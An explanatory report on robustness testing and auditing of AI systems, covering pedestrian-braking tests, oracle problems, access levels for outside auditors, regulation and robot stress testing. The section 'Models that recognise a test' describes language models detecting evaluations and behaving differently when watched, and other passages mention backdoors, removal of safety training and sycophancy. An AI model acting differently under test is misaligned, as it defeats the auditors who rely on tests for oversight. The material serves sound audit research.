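# Robustness Testing of AI Systems by Generating Scenarios That Reveal Failures

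## What robustness testing is and how it differs from conventional software testing

Robustness testing checks whether a system keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. Engineers have long applied it to operating systems and aircraft software, mostly by feeding a program damaged or nonsensical data and watching for a crash. They now also apply it to learned systems, such as pedestrian detectors, translation services and chatbots, whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data rather than entirely from rules that programmers wrote. Testers call the complete product or component being tested the "system under test". For a learned system, this nearly always includes a good deal of ordinary software around the trained model.

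A car might have two safety functions. A speed-limit function cuts engine power when the car exceeds a limit that the driver has set. A programmer wrote this function in a dozen lines of code. A pedestrian detector takes a camera image and returns boxes around the people in it, each with a confidence score, and the car brakes when a box with a high enough score lies in the car's path. The detector's developers trained a neural network on images in which annotators had marked the people. Whatever rule it uses to find a person is contained in the network's millions of numerical weights, rather than in code that someone wrote.

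### What a robustness claim has to contain

The statement that the detector is robust is too vague to test. ISO 24029, the international standard on the robustness of neural networks, is not much help. As cited in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, it defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which would include mud on the lens. In *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues object that such a definition is too abstract to use, and that one must first specify which aspect of performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and against which changes ("robustness to what"). They find the same gap in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires an appropriate level of robustness from high-risk systems but sets no metric or threshold.

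*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) lists four parts of a testable claim: the system, the behaviour required of it, the changes considered and the acceptance criterion. For the car, the claim might be that the complete braking system with a named software version (the system) stops without touching an adult who crosses the road (the behaviour), at night, from 40 km/h, in any ordinary clothing and under any street lighting (the changes), in at least 99 of every 100 runs (the criterion). If any part is missing, two competent testers could report opposite results from the same car. Owotogbe and colleagues add that evidence is specific to the change under test. A classifier that stays accurate when random noise covers the images may still fail in fog.

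Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, put a closely related idea into a formula. Call T the quantity that should stay stable, say the share of its speed that the car sheds before it reaches the pedestrian. Call M the thing that changes, say clothing, D the set of changes under consideration, and α the tolerance. Then T is robust to M if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D,

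where d measures the distance between the ordinary value of T and its value after someone has set M to m. The "do" matters. It stands for an intervention: the tester changes what the pedestrian wears and leaves everything else alone. Somebody who merely collected traffic recordings would find reflective clothing mostly at roadworks and accident scenes, and could not separate the effect of the clothing from that of the cones and flashing lights.

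### From invalid inputs to valid ones

Older definitions of robustness are narrower. *Robustness of software* (Ladkin, 2020) traces the standard definition to IEEE 610.12, a 1990 engineering glossary that defines robustness as the "degree to which a system or component can function correctly" with invalid inputs or under stressful environmental conditions. Ladkin doubts that the environmental part applies to software, since heat may stop a computer but does not change the sum of 2 and 3. That leaves invalid input, which he distinguishes from mistaken input. If a hospital database accepts body temperatures between 33 and 40°C, an entry of −30 is invalid. If a nurse measures 38 but types 36, the entry is mistaken but still valid.

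For the speed-limit function, invalid input would be a speed of −30 km/h, or the word "fifty" where a number belongs. NASA's software handbook lists noisy signals, malfunctions, and the reuse of software in a system with different interface specifications among the sources of such data. The defence is to check every value and reject the invalid ones. As Ladkin points out, mature industrial techniques can guarantee that a program never halts on a run-time error of this kind, so conventional software can be perfectly robust in the IEEE sense.

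The pedestrian detector is already nearly perfect by that standard, because it accepts any grid of pixels of the right size and returns zero or more boxes. Its serious failures occur on valid images.

*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes tests in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road in the dark. IIHS varied the street lighting and dressed the mannequin in black, in black with a reflective running jacket, in black with 3 cm reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or in white. The Subaru Forester stopped in all but one of its 53 runs, while the other two cars did far worse. The averages below, from the IIHS summary *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention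 sensors* (2025), give the share of its speed that each car shed before impact with low beams on.

| Car and street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
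| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Reflective strips on the joints help human drivers recognise a walking person, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for a pedestrian wearing them, under any lighting. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the strips broke up the human outline, though they could not establish the cause. They also caution that real safety clothing has its strips on bright fluorescent cloth, not on black. The American Automobile Association (AAA) partly addressed this limitation in its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), which tested the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews wear. Across four cars at night, the clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. The same tests found that night-time avoidance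 in general had risen from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, so the weakness remained even though the systems had otherwise improved considerably.

The Honda's row of zeros on the unlit road means that it hit the mannequin every time, whatever the mannequin was wearing. By a purely relative definition like the formula above, the car was therefore perfectly robust to clothing. Freiesleben and Grote avoid this absurd result by presupposing a model that already performs well under ordinary conditions. An absolute acceptance criterion avoids it more directly.

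Failures can also arise from things less conspicuous than reflective tape, such as a pedestrian's posture. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on photographs of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and sorted the people by posture. They found a bias against people with their legs straight and together, people with straight elbows and people seen from the side. People waiting at a kerb may stand with straight legs and arms, and people seen from the side are typically crossing in front of the car.

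### Where conventional methods lose their grip

A tester of the speed-limit function starts from a written requirement. The usual method, which Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) describe for a braking system in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, is to divide each input into ranges, such as speeds of 0 to 5, 5 to 30, 30 to 80 and 80 to 200 km/h, and assume that every value within a range gives the same test result. If 35 and 72 km/h are equivalent, the tester needs to try only one of them. For the detector, however, no document states the required output for each street scene, because nobody can list all the scenes. Ranges that look natural to a person also may not be uniform for the network. "Adult in dark clothes" looks like a single class, but within it the Mazda at 20 lux cut its speed by 84% in one case and did not slow at all in another, and the difference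 was a few strips of tape.

The code of the speed-limit function also shows testers where to look. It contains a branch that cuts the power if the speed exceeds the limit, so an experienced tester will try speeds just below, exactly at and just above the limit. Tools can then count how many of the program's branches the tests have executed. The detector's code has no comparable branches, because it runs much the same multiplications and additions on different numbers, whether the road is empty or there is a child on a bicycle. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that a set of tests activates, but it is far from obvious that activating more units means testing more of the situations that matter on a road. The fault may also lie outside the detector's code. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, locates possible bugs in the training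 data, the learning program and the framework on which it runs. Seca (2021) observes in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* that even a bug-free learning program can yield wrong behaviour, because the data take the place of the specification and may misrepresent the problem.

These differences change what a tester gains from looking inside a system. White-box testing uses internals such as source code, weights, activations or gradients, while black-box testing uses only the system's inputs and outputs. With a conventional program, reading the source is often the quickest way to find a fault. With the detector, gradients can guide a search by showing which pixel changes would lower a confidence score fastest, but a person who reads the weights learns almost nothing. Aggarwal, Shaikh and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Framework for Black-box AI Models*, describe a trade-off in which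 black-box methods carry over between many kinds of model, while white-box methods can be more effective on a given one. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish a further kind of access, "outside-the-box", to material such as documentation, training data and the developer's internal results. How much of this access a tester needs is disputed.

Outputs may also vary from run to run. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) treats this as part of the design of learned systems, which is a little too sweeping because a detector with fixed weights will normally return the same boxes for the same pixels. But a car never receives the same pixels twice, because sensor noise, the angle of approach and the timing of the braking command all shift slightly, and a chatbot usually draws its words at random from a distribution. A single pass is therefore weak evidence, and testers have to measure a failure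 rate instead of recording a pass or fail. If a system fails in one run out of ten and the runs are independent, it has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, chance of passing three runs in a row.

Kidd and Spivey repeated each condition up to three times, for a total of 167 runs, and reported collision rates of 84% for the Honda, 88% for the Mazda and 2% for the Subaru. These figures depend on the mixture of clothing and lighting tested, so they don't estimate collision rates on the road. Each average also rests on too few runs to settle finer differences. IIHS's summary notes that the Honda did better with the white-clad mannequin at 10 lux than at 20, whereas Kidd and Spivey, who ran no significance tests, write that they saw no evidence of harm from more light, and neither reading is secure. The zeros in the column for reflective strips are more reliable because they recur in two makes of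 car and at three levels of lighting.

Faults are also harder to repair in a learned system than in conventional software. If the speed-limit function cuts power one kilometre per hour too late, a programmer can correct the faulty comparison and work out what else the correction affects. The detector has no such line to correct. Its developers can collect images of people in reflective strips and retrain the network, but this may change weights that the network uses for every other image. The new version may detect people in strips and begin to miss people behind pushchairs. Wiesbrock and Großmann write that every bug a test uncovers in a conventional embedded system should be fixed, whereas in a learned system a targeted fix is barely possible and the system has to be retrained instead. Some statistical error will remain in any case, which is another reason to state in advance how much is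 acceptable.

### What carries over

Most of the car's software is still conventional, and conventional methods still find its faults. The best known is fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of random or deliberately malformed inputs and feeds them to the software under test. The name comes from a class project that Barton Miller set at the University of Wisconsin in 1988. His students threw random data at Unix utilities and crashed between a quarter and a third of them. Ballista, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, soon applied a similar method to operating systems under the name robustness testing. Modern fuzzers more often start from a valid file and alter it piece by piece, because programs reject purely random input before their deeper code runs.

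In the car, a fuzzer can corrupt the video stream on its way to the detector, or the messages that carry the detector's bounding boxes to the brake controller. Fuzzing owes much of its success to a very simple test for failure, which is whether the program crashes or hangs. It will not catch a missed pedestrian, because the detector can overlook someone and keep running normally.

Interface testing also carries over to AI systems, and it has become more important with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other software. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of disturbance, meaning any change a tester makes to an input or to the surroundings. A service may time out or return a malformed reply. A format may change harmlessly, as when a database lists its columns in a new order. Or a user may word a request differently, writing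 "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Only the third kind would be unfamiliar to a tester of ordinary distributed software.

Regression testing, which means rerunning all old tests after every change, matters more for the detector than for the speed-limit function because retraining can make the detector fail tests it used to pass. When outputs vary between runs, the tester has to compare the failure rates of the old and new versions, because a single new failure may be due to chance.

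### The test-generation loop

The methods for learned systems differ a good deal in detail, but most of them follow a common cycle.

1. The tester defines the space of scenarios. A scenario is a complete test situation, with the starting conditions and everything that happens to the system during the run. For the braking car a few variables span the space: speed, lighting, clothing, the pedestrian's path. A tester who also knows how likely each disturbance is in use can write that down as a probability distribution, the disturbance model, and so prefer plausible failures to freakish ones.
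2. The tester generates one scenario, by hand, at random, by altering an earlier one, or with a search algorithm. It has to satisfy test validity: the input could occur in use, and it still has the correct answer that the tester assumes. A mannequin in reflective strips meets the condition. An edited image in which the pedestrian has vanished, while the tester still expects a box around a person, does not.
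3. The system runs in the scenario, several times if its behaviour varies, and the tester records what it does.
4. A test oracle, which is whatever decides whether an observed behaviour is correct or a failure, delivers a verdict.
5. The tester uses the result to choose the next scenario. Graded results are worth more here than bare verdicts. If the car stopped two metres short in one run and ten centimetres short in another, the narrower escape is the better place from which to continue.
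6. Once a failure turns up, the tester strips away whatever the failure does not need. If the car hits the mannequin with and without street lamps, from the left and from the right, then lamps and direction drop out and the strips remain. The aim is to get from one bad run to a failure mode, a class of situations in which the system fails for a common reason or more often than allowed.
7. The developers repair the system.
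8. The tester runs the failing scenario again, together with its close variants and everything that passed before.

Aggarwal and colleagues at IBM built a tool that automates much of this for models accessed through a programming interface. The user registers the model, uploads its training data and picks a property to test. For a model that sorts texts into categories, the tool takes a sentence and adds typing errors, changes the tense, or paraphrases it by translating it into twenty other languages and back. The test counts as a failure if the category changes when the meaning should not have. For tabular data such as credit applications, the tool makes up for the model's lack of visible branches by training a decision tree to imitate the model and spreading test cases evenly over the tree's paths. On average, these cases covered 50% more paths than random data did. The paths belong to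 the tree rather than the model, so the tests may miss faults that the tree fails to imitate. The team tested six clients' text classifiers and found problems in all six, and retraining on the failed cases improved the models' accuracy and robustness. The team could not publish the problems for confidentiality reasons, so outsiders cannot judge how serious they were or whether the retraining broke anything else.

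### The oracle problem

The verdict causes more trouble than any other step in the loop. For the speed-limit function, the oracle is a line of arithmetic. For the detector, it depends on where the images come from. On a test track, the experimenters put the mannequin in the road themselves, so they know the right answer, and a collision is easy to see. However, a collision is a verdict on the whole car and doesn't show whether the network missed the mannequin or the brakes came on late. For images from ordinary streets, somebody has to mark every person by hand. If a chatbot summarises a contract or answers a medical question, there may be no single right answer to compare with. Aleti (2023), in *Software Testing of Generative AI Systems*, adds that human judges often disagree about such outputs, and that labelling enough of them for testing can be infeasible.

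The oracle problem is that a tester can generate any number of inputs but has no practical way to tell whether the outputs are right. The problem predates machine learning. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* credits a 1982 paper by Elaine Weyuker with the term "non-testable" for such programs.

Partial oracles let testers detect some failures without knowing the correct output. One is a safety invariant, a condition that must hold throughout a run whatever the input, such as that the car never touches a person. Another is a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the outputs of two related inputs must relate. In differential testing, a tester runs several independently built systems on the same input and investigates any disagreement. This method misses errors that all the systems share. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in 1986 that separately written programs do make the same mistakes,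 and detectors trained on the same public images should be even more likely to.

### Benchmarks, proofs and what testing can establish

The most familiar way to evaluate a learned system is to measure its average accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of examples, but this does not measure robustness. Developers usually set aside part of their data at random and measure the system's error on it. This gives a good estimate of generalization, the field's term for performance on further data of the same kind. Freiesleben and Grote treat robustness separately because the data in use are rarely of quite the same kind. A model that has only seen cows on pasture may learn the shortcut that grass means cow, an example that Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, repeats from earlier work. Held-out photographs from the same pastures will not expose this shortcut, but a photograph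 of a cow on a beach will.

An average also doesn't show where the errors fall, so the bias against certain postures could go unnoticed when overall scores were good. It also depends on settings that aren't reported in the figure itself, such as the confidence threshold. In tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, the detector ALFNet missed 7% of pedestrians when every box counted and 61% when only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.75 counted. The network was the same in both cases, so a robustness claim has to specify the threshold as well as the network.

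Another weakness of fixed tests is that developers can design systems to suit them. Before 2024, the IIHS rated night-time performance separately, using mannequins that always wore a black shirt and blue trousers. The Honda CR-V was rated "advanced" in this test. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequins may encourage narrow designs, and they recommend that testing organisations vary the clothes. For language models, the problem is contamination. Aleti notes that training data collected from the internet can include a public benchmark's questions and answers, which inflates the score.

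Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a property holds for every input in a defined region, including inputs that nobody has tested. This is practical for the speed-limit function. For a neural network, one can sometimes prove that changing pixel values by less than a certain amount will not alter the output for a given image. But the region that matters here is the set of all images that show a person in the road, and nobody can yet define that set mathematically, so no proof can cover it. Wiesbrock and Großmann judge that the variety of possible inputs limits formal methods to simple situations.

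Testing needs no such definition, but its conclusions are weaker. It can show that a system fails but, except in trivial cases, not that it never will. The speed-limit function is close to a trivial case. If it takes whole-number speeds from 0 to 300 and as many possible limits, a computer can run all 90,601 combinations in well under a second and establish whether any of them fails. The number of possible colour images of one million pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has more than seven million digits. Most of those images are meaningless noise, but the ones that show a street are still far too many to try. A long search that finds no failure is therefore evidence about the inputs the tester tried, and any statement about the rest requires statistical assumptions about how the tester chose the ones they tried.

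## Outside audits of AI models, where the tester can only send queries

Outside auditors of large AI models can usually only send queries and read the answers, without seeing how the model produced them. IIHS had the same limitation when it tested its three cars. Its staff drove them at a mannequin and recorded what happened. When reflective strips made two of the cars fail, Kidd and Spivey suspected a reason but could not confirm it.

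Owotogbe and colleagues define an audit as judging whether the available evidence supports a stated robustness claim. Test results are only one kind of evidence, alongside logs, training data and the developer's own records. The company whose model is being audited largely determines how much of this evidence the auditor sees.

Companies limit auditors to queries partly to protect trade secrets. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI system. Lawmakers have mostly respected such concerns. California's Consumer Privacy Act states that its section on risk assessments does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires confidentiality and professional secrecy in audits of large online platforms.

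Security is another reason to limit testers to queries. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely removed a language model's safety measures, so a thief could soon have an unguarded copy. Even with partial access, an evaluator who sees the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next words may be able to work out its size and architecture, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

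Many testers are customers. A hospital that uses a chatbot through a programming interface can see its replies but can't inspect the model, and the interface may limit how many replies the hospital can request. The company that sold the chatbot may also lack full access if it built the product from one firm's language model, another's search engine and a third's content filter. In that case, no one in the chain could hand over the complete system. Journalists and academics often test a product without telling its maker, so they have only the access that the public has.

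### Why code and weights would not settle the matter

When Google lobbied the EU over a draft of the AI Act in 2021, it argued that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and Google had an obvious interest in making it. But Google was largely right about source code alone, because a language model's code, like the pedestrian detector's, does much the same arithmetic whether the answer is good or bad.

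Cen and Alur consider what else a company might give auditors. The training data may show that some group of people is badly under-represented, which is a reason to test the model on that group. But developers can train many different models on the same data, and these may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness depending on the architecture, the settings and the learning algorithm. The training procedure and the architecture without its weights also narrow down what the model could be like but don't determine how it behaves.

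They can still give an auditor good reason for suspicion. Cen and Alur recount that around 2017 Facebook's ranking system gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen that weight in 2017 could have asked about its purpose, but would have needed the running system to see its effect.

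A model's weights determine how it behaves, but an auditor has to run the model to observe that behavior. The model is also only part of the system under test. A commercial chatbot also includes filters, hidden instructions and connections to other software. Suppose a patient asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller and gets an answer, then asks again with a spelling mistake and gets a refusal. The fault may lie in a filter, which is not part of the weights. If so, an auditor who had only the weights would see the model answer both questions well and would miss the failure.

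### What each level of access adds

Auditors distinguish four levels of access, which Casper and colleagues set out in detail.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries of the auditor's choice | That a failure exists, and how often it occurs on the inputs tried |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probability of each possible word | How close a correct answer came to being wrong |
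| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to retrain the model | Some failures that queries miss, abilities that the model normally does not show, and sometimes the part of the network responsible |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data and internal test results | Whether test questions were in the training data, what the developer knew, and what it did about it |

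White-box access includes grey-box access, which includes the ability to send queries. Outside-the-box access is separate from these. An auditor may have all the weights of an openly released model but no record of its training data, or may read extensive documentation of a proprietary model without having access to the model itself.

Even a little internal information can make a robustness test more sensitive. Suppose a model that must answer yes or no says yes to both a question and a reworded version of it. With queries alone, the two results look identical. An auditor who can also see that the probability of "yes" fell from 99% to 51% knows that the rewording nearly changed the answer, which makes similar rewordings the obvious next tests.

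Documents showing which tests the developer has run let an auditor spend the available time on others. Casper and colleagues add that access to the developer's code can save an auditor weeks or months of work in setting up a retraining experiment. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets have also searched them and found hateful and child-abuse-related content that earlier checks had overlooked.

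Charnock and colleagues also count time as part of access. In the cases they reviewed, auditors had anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for dangerous behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025. An auditor who finds a failure on the fourth day of such a short audit can report it, but will hardly have time to work out which class of inputs causes it.

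Access beyond queries remains uncommon. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders often get only a programming interface, at the developer's discretion, and very little access to internals, training data or internal test results. One exception is a pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Taking part does not oblige the companies to give such access again.

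### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than queries. Their first argument is that there are too many possible inputs to test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Guessing will seldom find a backdoor, a trigger that somebody planted during training and that changes the model's behaviour whenever it appears. An auditor who also has access to the model's gradients can use them to search for weaknesses that no person would think of.

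This argument is stronger for attacks than for ordinary use. White-box searches against language models often produce gibberish-looking strings, which matter if the robustness claim covers deliberate attackers, but a claim about customers who make typing errors needs different tests. Casper and colleagues also concede that some query-only methods, including prompts written by hand, are competitive against language models. Auditors can also develop attacks on an openly available model and then send them to the closed one as ordinary queries. Researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of 2023, this way. Casper and colleagues read this as evidence that black-box attacks often rely on white-box access to another model, but it is equally evidence that a tester without white-box access to the target can get some of the benefit.

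Their point about components is harder to answer, because an auditor who can only send queries cannot separate the model from the filters around it. In the painkiller example, the auditor could report the refusal but could not tell the developer which part to repair. If the developer only trains the model on the reported case, the underlying fault may remain. To find the faulty part, the auditor needs a description of the product and a way to switch the filter off, but not a copy of the weights.

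A developer that knows the test queries can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who uses the developer's own interface may reveal the queries to the developer, so secrecy helps only until the first run. New variants of each question protect better, since a developer that has patched one wording will not necessarily have patched the next.

The most ambitious argument for internal access is that it could help show that a failure does not exist, which queries alone cannot establish. Casper and colleagues hope that understanding the network's computations could supply such evidence, and they give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the person it is talking to. An auditor who suspects that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently can use queries to compare pairs of conversations, but finding no difference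 in a hundred pairs is weak evidence about the next one. An auditor with internal access can try to train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from the network's activations. If that proves impossible, the model probably has no information on which to base its pandering.

The logic is sound, but the test will rarely show that the model lacks the information. If a user writes "as a conservative", a competent language model will almost certainly represent that somewhere. The auditor then knows only that the model could treat the two users differently, and must return to queries to find out whether it does. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis to large models.

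Cen and Alur argue that a bad answer from the trained model is direct evidence about that model, whereas a gap in the training data is only a hint. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component. They conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access, and their argument is convincing, though limited. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, illustrates the problem with auditing without such access. The law's rules direct auditors to records of past use and allow invented test cases only where those records are too few. The records cover only people who applied, whereas an auditor who can send queries can change one line of an application and see whether the score changes.

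Cen and Alur also value black-box tests because they work on any model that accepts the same kind of input. An auditor can compare competing products and rerun an old test after the developer has replaced the whole network. However, developers can prepare for a standard test.

Their remaining argument is that queries expose fewer secrets. That is true, but a company can reduce the risk of deeper access. It can let auditors run their own analyses on its servers without copying the weights, or let them develop tests on a mock model and then run those tests on the real one itself. It can also bring auditors into a secure room on its premises. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities, and note that AI companies already trust employees whom their rivals regularly try to recruit. They admit that nobody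 has yet designed an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure at once. Charnock and colleagues add that safeguards take up staff time at the company. The risk therefore justifies careful and expensive safeguards, but it is a weak reason to refuse deeper access altogether.

The two sides disagree less than their opposing conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not sufficient in every context. They consider access to the entire training process often unnecessary, because an audit meant for many systems cannot adapt to the peculiarities of each. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the stakes call for closer scrutiny. The access a robustness audit needs depends largely on who is trying to show what. An auditor who wants to demonstrate a failure needs only queries, because the failing answer is the evidence. A company that wants others to believe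 failures are rare should have to offer more. It could begin with its internal test results and an exact description of the product, since disclosing these would harm it less than disclosing the weights.

### Models that recognise a test

Software can behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. The engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and applied the full pollution controls only then, as became public in 2015. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that a human hiring manager can behave well while an auditor is watching, but that an AI system's behaviour in a black-box audit is "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in ordinary use.

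Nobody has to program such a switch into a language model. The model can learn to recognize tests, because test questions are often tidier than real ones or place it in an improbable dilemma. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading models a mixture of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Much stronger models have appeared since then, so the figure is a poor guide to how well current ones would do.

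A model that detects a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. To find out, a tester has to change whether the model classifies the situation as a test while keeping everything else the same, which is difficult with queries alone. A tester can imitate the style of real users, or take questions from real conversations, add a disturbance such as a typing error, and compare the answers to the two versions. But if the model classifies both versions as test questions, matching answers show only that it is robust during tests.

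Internal access helps testers check whether a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed activation patterns associated with that awareness, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more. An auditor who could only send queries could not have run this experiment. Because suppressing a pattern alters the model, the researchers need controls to show that the alteration itself did not cause the misbehaviour.

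Chains of thought are an easier way to get information. Charnock and colleagues write that they can help an evaluator tell a model that cannot do a task from one that only appears unable to. If a model writes that a question looks like a test, this is important evidence for the auditor. The absence of such a remark is much weaker evidence because, as Casper and colleagues note, the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning.

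The guarantee also assumes that the auditor and the public use the same model. Developers update models often and may test one version and release another. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators keep access to the version they tested, so others can repeat the work.

### What practitioners and the law ask for

Owotogbe and colleagues studied what a robustness audit should include. They searched 2,890 publications, kept the 74 that met their criteria, and used those to derive 43 requirements for any robustness auditing method. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate all 43, and received 5,504 ratings and 586 substantive comments. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement or strong agreement. The team classed 41 of the requirements as strongly supported and the other two as supported.

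The practitioners' comments on access mainly refined the conditions under which auditors could obtain and use evidence. Their comments also led to a 44th requirement, on external components and dependencies on suppliers. The literature had not produced this requirement, though it describes the everyday situation of a company that builds on somebody else's model. Because it came out of the survey, the respondents never rated it. Agreement among respondents was high, but it is easier to agree on general requirements than on a particular company's decision to open its records. Nobody has yet tried the list in a real audit.

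Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, without setting a threshold, and to perform consistently. Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting both requirements, and Owotogbe and colleagues give the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Providers need to check the Act's current text for the date that applies to their product. The Act does not always require an outside auditor. Cen and Alur explain that either the provider or an independent body carries out the assessment, depending on whether suitable technical standards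 exist.

The EU has a separate code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It calls for signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues note, does not specify what that means in practice. The code refers to best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes, and they propose reading these as black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively. Their reading has no legal force.

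In the United States, the commitment is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's internal safety controls are working, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). On 3 December, the White House announced that each company would hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the auditor's task as "to monitor model safety". That could mean testing the model itself, but an auditor could satisfy the accord's wording by checking that the company follows its own procedures.

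In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai has a commercial interest in stricter rules because Schellman sells such assessments, but the omissions are real. After the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that they would welcome evaluators inside their companies, a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for such an arrangement, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

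Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists five commitments from the December announcement, with their deadlines. None specifies what the auditor may see or when the auditor must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December and giving the auditor the same interface that its customers use.

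## Robot software tested by corrupting its messages

Robots are easier to test from the inside than commercial chatbots. A robot's software usually consists of many separate programs, called components, that exchange messages over an internal network. One component might estimate the robot's speed, another plan its route and a third drive the wheels. Anyone who can connect to the network can read and alter these messages. The National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for this called Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures (ASTAA). According to NREC's *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems*, ASTAA needs no access to source code, so testers can treat each component as a black box. They still see more than a customer would, and can often tell which component failed.

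### Ballista's dictionary of bad values

ASTAA grew out of Ballista, the Carnegie Mellon project that applied robustness testing to operating systems in the 1990s. A program uses an operating system's services by calling functions. The function "read", for instance, copies data from a file into memory. The program supplies a number that identifies the file, an address in memory and the number of bytes to copy.

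In *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998) explain that Ballista took its inputs from lists of test values that the team wrote for each data type, not for each function. The list for whole numbers included 0, 1, −1 and the largest number the type can hold. Combining 13 values for the file, 15 for the address and 16 for the length gave "read" 3,120 test cases. Other functions used the same lists, so 190 values for 20 data types were enough to test 233 functions.

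The lists also contained ordinary values, because one bad value can hide another. On several systems, a request to write zero bytes succeeds even if the memory address is invalid. The bad address causes a crash only when the length is normal.

Ballista's test oracle was the rule "doesn't crash, doesn't hang", which needs no description of what a function should do. Ballista therefore could not detect what Kropp and colleagues call a silent failure, in which a function accepts invalid input and reports success.

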